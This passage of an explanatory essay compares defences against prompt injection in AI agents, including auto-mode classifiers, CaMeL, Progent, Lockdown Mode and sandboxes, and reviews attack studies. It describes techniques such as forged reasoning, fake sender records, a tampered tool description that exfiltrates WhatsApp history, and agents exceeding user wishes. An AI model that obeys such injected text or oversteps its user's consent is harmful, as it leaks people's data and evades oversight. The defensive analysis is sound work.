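Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's two parts. The first scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. The second is a separate language model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Injected text therefore cannot reach the second model directly, though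 it can still influence the agent.

If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Hiding untrusted content from the second model borrows an idea from structural fixes, but the check is still partial because it relies on the model's judgement of whether the user would have wanted each action. Microsoft's macro block did not depend on identifying which macros were harmful.

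In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks attacking the check. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

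In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Filters and training

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted content, or put a filter in front of the model. Both approaches depend on recognising an attack, as MySpace's filter did.

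In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

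The results show that a low score on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker. They don't show how often such defences fail in everyday use, because the researchers allowed themselves far more computing power than an ordinary criminal would probably use on one victim.

Results from 2026 look much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 indirect injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a similar automatic review in the Codex coding agent, followed the injection in 5.83% of attempts.

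Most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves. With the automatic check and all permission prompts turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. This suggests that training can now achieve much more than the 2025 results implied.

However, the test is closer to 72 observations than to 720, because ten attempts at one scenario are not ten separate attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to the later models, but nobody had adapted them to those models. Nasr and colleagues called for tests with attacks adapted in this way.

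Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against injection. Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

Developers publish other test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

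The same model's results can vary widely with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. It also notes that the model did far worse in a browser before safeguards. Buyers therefore need the figure for the product they intend to use.

These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes that model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released a newer generation in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

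### How small failure rates add up

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model Anthropic has since replaced, shows how well this formula works. In a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack against it succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

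| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula's prediction is close to the measured rate after ten attempts but far too high after 100. The measured figures imply an average success rate of about 4% per attempt over the first ten, but less than 0.7% over the next 90, so the attempts were evidently not independent. The most likely explanation is that some situations were much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeeded early, while repeated attempts on most of the rest kept failing.

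The gap is partly good news, because it suggests a model can be very hard to attack in some situations even if its average looks poor. But the single-attempt figure greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. A February 2026 system card showed the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards.

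Attackers can also try an injection once on many agents instead of repeatedly on one. If 1,000 agents read the same malicious page and each has a 4.7% chance of obeying its instructions, 47 will obey on average. That average holds even if the agents don't fail independently, but if they all run the same model, the actual number could be far higher or lower.

A correctly written parameterised query never lets a visitor's text become a command, however many times someone tries. Willison (2025) makes a similar point about detectors in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calling a 99% score "a failing grade" in application security.

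### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for agents. It sets the agent's actions before any model reads untrusted content.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL first gives this request to a "privileged" language model, which sees nothing else. The model writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that might look like this:

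```
message = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.

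If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return the wrong address. It cannot add a step that deletes files or forwards the inbox, because the program already exists and the model cannot change it.

A wrong address can still do harm. If the user asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document, an attacker could have it sent to themselves. Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in 2023, and credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this weakness in his design.

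CaMeL handles this by labelling every value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter treats Bob's address as untrusted because it came from an email. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. If a rule allowed the assistant to send mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter would refuse to send the reminder to an unfamiliar address or would ask the user first.

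Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and office work, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. But the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens, whereas parameterised queries often made databases faster.

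CaMeL's structure protects the plan, but its protection of the values depends on rules that somebody has to write and maintain. A rule that often asks the user for approval brings back the problem of people clicking "yes" without thinking. CaMeL also does not try to stop an injection from producing a misleading summary, and its developers found indirect ways for private data to leak.

Some tasks don't fit the design well. A user may want an agent to read an email and do whatever it asks, so the agent cannot choose all its actions before reading it. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have the same difficulty, since they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, addressed this by having the privileged model write a much longer program that covers situations the agent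 might meet, such as a pop-up about cookies. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks. A misleading screen could still steer them down the wrong branch of the program, for example to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues did not use CaMeL's rules about values, because a rule that makes sense for "send email" has no obvious equivalent for "click here".

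Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the whole plan before it starts. CaMeL applies its rules only when an agent is about to act, so a long task can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* translates the plan, which is written as a program, into a mathematical model and tests it against rules about the order of events. For example, a rule may require a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks the rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can write a new plan before the agent acts.

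To use CaMeL in an existing agent, developers have to rebuild the agent around it. This is probably a larger obstacle than the tasks the agent can no longer complete.

### Rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add because it leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before it is carried out. It follows the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. A language model writes a list of permitted actions based on the user's request, and ordinary software blocks everything else.

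In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the language model proposes new permissions to read mail and post messages. Software compares the old and new rules mathematically and finds that the new ones would let the agent do more, so somebody has to approve the change. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.

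One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule permits it to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. The agent then posts the summary as planned. Even if the injection had also led the model that writes the rules to add permission to send email, that new permission would have needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent did not make the agent much less useful. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which should reduce approval fatigue, but the protection still depends on who approves them. Progent can also approve all changes automatically, which removes the safeguard.

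Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the AgentDojo test three times, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The protection held, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. A stronger model might write better rules that let the agent complete more tasks. The adaptive attack was fairly weak, since it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think disguising the malicious request may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They call the result one small data point and note that nobody has tested this kind of defence as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested filters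 and training.

Progent is a structural defence against actions outside its rules, but it cannot help much if the task already permits the harmful action, such as sending email to any address. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not address attacks on the text an agent produces, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. Outlook's list of blocked file types was much simpler to maintain, because one list could serve every user.

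### Closing the exits

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes the simplest approach to data theft by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing connections, so that an injection can't send out the data it finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that enterprise customers had the option from February 2026, about four months before personal accounts.

Lockdown Mode, like Outlook's block on attached programs, restricts a whole category without judging whether a particular item is harmful. It also resembles a Content Security Policy, which can limit where a web page sends data. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that an injection can still reach the model, for example through a saved copy of a web page. The model could then give the user a false answer even though it could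 not send their data away.

Exceptions can weaken this approach, as they did with the two older defences. Many sites kept a Content Security Policy but allowed "unsafe-inline", which made it almost useless against injected scripts. Lockdown Mode lets administrators choose which connected apps remain available, because many companies need them, and each of these apps could leak data. Users can also turn the mode off for a single conversation, and it does not affect network access in Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*.

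The biggest difference from Outlook's block on emailed programs is how much users lose. Few people needed to email programs, but Lockdown Mode disables live web browsing, file downloads, "deep research" and agent mode itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Those features are most of the product for someone who uses ChatGPT as an agent. This helps explain why OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents the mode as an optional setting for people at higher risk.

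At the same time, OpenAI introduced a weaker measure for everyone else, "Elevated Risk" labels on features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex that may add risk. The labels inform users but do not block anything, so they are closer to Word's macro warning than to Outlook's blocking of attachments.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Office's Protected View did something similar for documents from the internet. A sandboxed agent may still follow injected instructions, but it cannot leak customer records that it cannot reach. Anything inside the sandbox remains exposed.

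Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but users have to turn it on. Anthropic describes it as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer may need to download a library, test a website and publish the result in one afternoon. Each exception makes the agent more useful but also lets an injection do more. People left Protected View for a similar reason, because they could not edit documents in it.

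A shared resource can also undermine the separation, as temporary storage did in the Cline compromise.

The protection a sandbox gives does not depend on how well the model resists injection. Even after seeing Anthropic's test results, Willison wrote that he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

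## Where the comparison with earlier vulnerabilities fails

The lasting fixes for the four older vulnerabilities were structural. In a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix, and that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect one.

### The argument, premise by premise

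The argument has four steps:

1. A database handles commands and values differently. A command is something the database does, and a value is something it stores or uses in a query.
2. The fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. With a parameterised query, the database can never interpret a visitor's text as a command.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote that text.
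4. Detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text therefore try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and none of them can do what a parameterised query does.

David C concludes that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but a company using a language model can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

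Schneier reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by comparing language models with telephone networks. Telephone companies could move their control signals off the voice channel because callers did not need to control the exchange with their voices. A language model, however, is useful because what it reads changes what it does. When an assistant answers a customer's complaint, for example, the answer has to depend on what the complaint says. Even if engineers could completely separate instructions from data, doing so would remove much of what people pay for.

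Both writers leave open the possibility of a fix. David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will find one, and Schneier expects that a researcher will eventually work out how to separate the two paths.

### How well the premises hold

The first two premises are correct, at least for programs that use parameterised queries. SQL injection was fixable because SQL has an exact grammar. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) points out that a well-defined program reads every SQL query, so rules about punctuation are enough to protect that program. A language model processes a prompt in a way that is opaque and partly random. According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), surveys of older web security generally assume predictable processing and clear trust boundaries, which language models lack.

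The third premise is less secure. A model that predicts the next token may also keep track of who wrote what, since that could help it predict well. Developers already try to make models do this. They label each part of a prompt with a role, such as the user's request, the model's own reasoning or material from a tool, and train the model to follow instructions only from some roles. The provider's software adds the labels and normally disables any fake label that a stranger types. This makes the labels harder to forge than the tones that controlled old telephone exchanges, which a caller could reproduce exactly. But the labels help only if the model relies on them.

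### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely much more on how a text sounds. Its first test added forged reasoning, written in the style of a model's own reasoning, to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models from 2025 refused nearly all the requests without the forged reasoning but complied about 60% of the time when it was added. Absurd arguments, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

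The researchers then had another language model reword each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the typical phrases and sentence structure. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The two versions mean the same thing to a human reader and carried the same label, so the style must have made the difference.

They took neutral passages from the web, put each one under five labels, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because each passage was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to real conversations with four open models. When they labelled a user's messages as material from a tool, the models still represented the text as 76–88% user and at most 20% tool.

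This means the third premise is slightly too strong. Labels do affect the model's internal state, or the classifier would have had nothing to learn. But style has the same effect more strongly, so when the two conflict, the model follows the style, which an attacker controls.

The drop from 61% to 10% applies to forged reasoning, which most indirect injections don't use. For ordinary injections, the evidence comes from a test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file after reading a web page. Every attempt used the same command with different surrounding text, and some versions claimed to come from the user. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a real user, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was strongest.

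A fix inside the model would therefore need a marker of where text came from that a writer cannot imitate and that affects the model more than the text's style does. Researchers have tried repeating a source marker throughout the text and building it into the numbers that represent each token. They could use the classifier to test whether such a method changes how a model represents the source or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

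Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly do the latter, which has drawbacks. A model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also treat its user's requests that way. In a longer June 2026 account of the study, they report that the newest commercial models mostly resist forged reasoning, but seem to do so by discounting their own reasoning.

The study's internal measurements cover four models of modest size, and it lists clean separation between roles as an open question. Some descriptions of the study go further than this evidence. Willison (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took it to confirm that models cannot separate privileged from untrusted text. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes Ye as seeing "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". Schneier on Security's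 *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* seems more accurate in saying that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

### Separation outside the model

Even if no fix exists inside the model, developers can still enforce a separation outside it. David C recommends this and considers it more important to limit an agent's actions with ordinary software than to keep malicious text away from the model. Parameterised queries also work outside the text, through how a program passes its query to the database. CaMeL sets an agent's plan before any model reads untrusted content, which shows that a comparable separation is possible for some tasks.

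David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do. The rule would stop the theft of private files, but it would also stop the agent from checking its owner's calendar before answering a stranger who asks for a meeting.

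Summers and colleagues want databases and operating systems to enforce such rules so that the developers of each agent don't have to, just as databases took over access control from individual applications. In their prototype, the database marks everything that users or agents write as unchecked, and withholds any result that depends on unchecked text. This protects every agent that uses the database, but somebody still has to decide what counts as checked. Summers and colleagues suggest approval by a user or a search for suspicious patterns, both partial fixes discussed earlier.

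Controls outside the model weaken the fourth step of the National Cyber Security Centre's argument. The model may remain confusable, but an agent also includes the software around the model, and parts of that software can have structural protection. Adding this protection limits what the agent can do.

### Agents as fallible staff

Another reply is that agents don't need a complete fix, because companies already rely on people who can be deceived. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company's software limits how much the employee can refund and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person would need in the same job and apply the same controls to the agent.

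According to OpenAI, the most effective injections now resemble confidence tricks. In 2025, outside researchers reported one in which an email about a company restructuring listed ordinary tasks and claimed that the assistant had permission to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests. To catch it, a filter would have had to detect that the permission was false, which nothing in the email's wording showed. ChatGPT now also checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either blocks the transfer or asks the user.

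Comparing agents with staff is reasonable when deciding how to limit damage, but an agent may fail differently from a person. When a reader made the same comparison in 2024, Schneier replied that it also matters whether people and AI make the same kinds of mistakes. People have thousands of years of experience with human assistants and very little with artificial ones.

Schneier on Security gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any employee would refuse, and one who was unsure would ask a manager. People stop when something feels wrong, while a language model tends to answer anyway. Still, people are far from immune to manipulation. Around the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees.

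The biggest difference may be that millions of agents can run the same model, whereas employees differ from one another. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, and employees can warn each other. An attacker can privately test a message on the model the victims use. Ye and colleagues estimate that someone could try thousands of versions of a web page in an hour. Agents with the same average failure rate as people could therefore be much more dangerous, because many of them could fail at once.

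### Phishing as a rival precedent

If agents are like staff, phishing may be a better precedent than any of the four software flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the architecture of language models.

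The objection is right about the cause, which affects who should be responsible. A company cannot redesign its customers, but it chooses which model to sell and what to connect it to. Prompt injection is an engineering problem, and the comparison should not be used as an excuse to treat it as unavoidable.

The cause of a vulnerability matters less for predicting what will happen than whether anyone can find a way to block the attack without blocking ordinary work. Nobody has found one that covers every case of phishing, because companies have to read messages from strangers, and some genuine messages ask for money or information. Companies therefore limit what one deceived person can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve a large payment.

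Some parts of phishing have structural fixes. A hardware security key will not log in to a fake website, even if its owner believes the site is real. This protects the login, much as outside controls can protect an agent's actions, but the owner is no harder to fool and could still pay a false invoice.

Phishing and related fraud have never been contained. If prompt injection follows the same course, there will be no single date when a fix becomes the default. Defenders will close some routes, attackers will move to others, and losses will become a regular part of using agents. That would be a worse outcome than most websites had with SQL injection, but people kept using email despite phishing.

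Defenders also have more chances to stop an attack after the injection succeeds. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection is only the first of several steps. An attacker who wants to steal data, for example, still has to find it and send it out. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so defenders may be able to detect them early by logging failed actions.

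### False data instead of commands

Even a perfect separation of commands from data would leave agents open to a related attack. Suppose a user tells an agent to act only on emails from Alice. The agent receives each email as a record with a sender and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the agent can trust it, but a stranger can write anything in the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that a stranger can make part of the body look like a second record, with Alice as its sender. The agent then follows its user's instruction but acts on an email that Alice never wrote.

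They express the difference from an ordinary injection in two formulas, simplified here. *I* stands for the instructions, *T* for trusted data such as the sender's name, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*.

| Attack | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Injected command | model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*) |
| False data | model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*) |

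The model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions in the first case and trusted data in the second. A defence that protects only the instructions, *I*, misses the second attack.

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. In one test, an agent was summarising product reviews on a shopping site. A malicious review contained a false description of the page's "Buy Now" button, and the agent clicked the button to read more reviews. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but did not say what it was about to click. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because Atlas gives each button a random code that an attacker cannot predict, much like the one-time token in a Content Security Policy.

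Coding agents had the same weakness. A developer might tell an agent to apply only fixes that a project's maintainers recommend, but when Choi and colleagues made a stranger's comment look like a maintainer's, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI accepted it.

A comparison of defences on AgentDojo used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Injected commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, with or without extra defences, but false data was far more effective.

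| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest rules | 0% | 36.5% |

With only its fixed plan and no rules about where data may go, CaMeL let 25.0% of the attacks succeed. The strictest rules stopped every attack, but the agent could then do fewer than half as many tasks as before.

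Escaping works well against cross-site scripting, but it was not practical against prompt injection either. An attacker who targets a browser or database has to use the exact punctuation it recognises, so a program can find and neutralise it. Language models accepted punctuation that no ordinary program would have. Choi and colleagues tried removing every character that might mislead a model. On one common data format, this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the removed characters also appear in web addresses and file names.

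The test used only 108 false-data attacks, all written by the researchers, who knew how each agent arranged its data. Newer models may do better if their makers train them against this attack, as they have against injected commands. But the results suggest that testing an agent with injected commands alone is not enough to judge its safety.

A supplier's invoice can contain a fraudster's bank details where the real ones belong, and a parameterised query would store them just as safely. Ye and colleagues expect sellers to adjust the tone of their product pages until shopping agents recommend them more often. That might be legal, and it would involve no commands or false statements.

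### Who can change agents, and how quickly

The institutions around agents differ from those around the older flaws as much as the technology does, and some of the differences help defenders. Preventing SQL injection and cross-site scripting depended on the habits of thousands of developers, but a few companies make the models behind most agents. These companies run the models on their own servers, so an improvement can reach every user without anyone installing it. OpenAI updated Atlas's agent this way in December 2025, whereas Outlook users in 2001 had to buy a new version to have attachments blocked by default.

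Agent makers have also had more warning. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection before agents were common, and they keep finding new forms. OpenAI's automated attacker, which found the resignation-letter attack, tests each injection on a simulated agent and uses the result to improve the next attempt. It can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In 1995, Microsoft had no comparable way to discover the next macro virus.

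But quick updates are less valuable if they only partly fix the problem. Microsoft changed the model behind Copilot during its dispute over the Word worm, but the attack still worked. Attackers also benefit when many products use the same model, because an injection that works on a popular model may work in thousands of products. Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on six models, and it worked on all of them.

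The model makers also don't control everything an agent can do. Users and businesses connect models to tools from many sources, so in this respect agents resemble the web more than Office. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A user had connected an assistant to WhatsApp and to a second tool that supplied a random fact each day. The second tool later changed its own description, and reading the new one made the assistant send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. The assistant sent the messages through the WhatsApp connector, which the user had already approved and which was working as intended.

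Prompt injections are also harder to reproduce. A malicious SQL query either works on a particular page or does not, so a programmer can correct the page and check that the attack has stopped. A prompt injection that works half the time may fail during a test and succeed the next day. Developers have to repeat each test many times and can still only estimate how often the attack works.

Attackers can use AI to find and refine attacks too. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and that they approached 1% of the prompts it observed. The rise suggests growing interest, but the count doesn't measure harm and may include tests and harmless attempts. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells protection.

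The least favourable difference is that agents become more useful as they get more access. The older fixes restricted things that ordinary users rarely needed to do, but an agent's users regularly want it to act on what other people write. A colleague's email may ask for a file, and the user may want the agent to send it, so a rule against acting on such requests would block ordinary work as well as attacks. Schneier on Security suggests that buyers can have only two of three qualities in an agent: fast, smart and secure. A restaurant could choose fast and secure by training an agent only to take orders and pass everything else to a manager, but someone who buys a general assistant wants it to handle a wide range of requests itself.

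### Pressures on agent makers

Central control, one of the forces that produced the older fixes, is already having an effect. Anthropic could make auto mode the default for most Claude Code users within months of releasing it. Publicity is also having an effect, because model makers publish how often injections succeed against their products. Buyers can compare these figures, whereas buyers of Office in the 1990s had none to compare. This eases Anderson's used-car problem a little, though the makers choose or pay for many of the tests.

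Legal pressure is only beginning, with the EU's new liability rules. No disaster on the scale of ILOVEYOU has yet forced a change.

Partial fixes for prompt injection are still easier to adopt than structural ones, because there is no equivalent of the object-relational mapper, which made the structural fix for SQL injection the easier option. People also increasingly need the feature that makes agents vulnerable, as they did with scripts on the web.

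David C worries mainly about timing. In this account, databases were already a core part of many websites by the time SQL injection attacks peaked, and few sites had protected themselves. Companies are now building language models into most applications in the same way. If they leave security until later, any strict fix will break things that people depend on, as Microsoft's macro block did.
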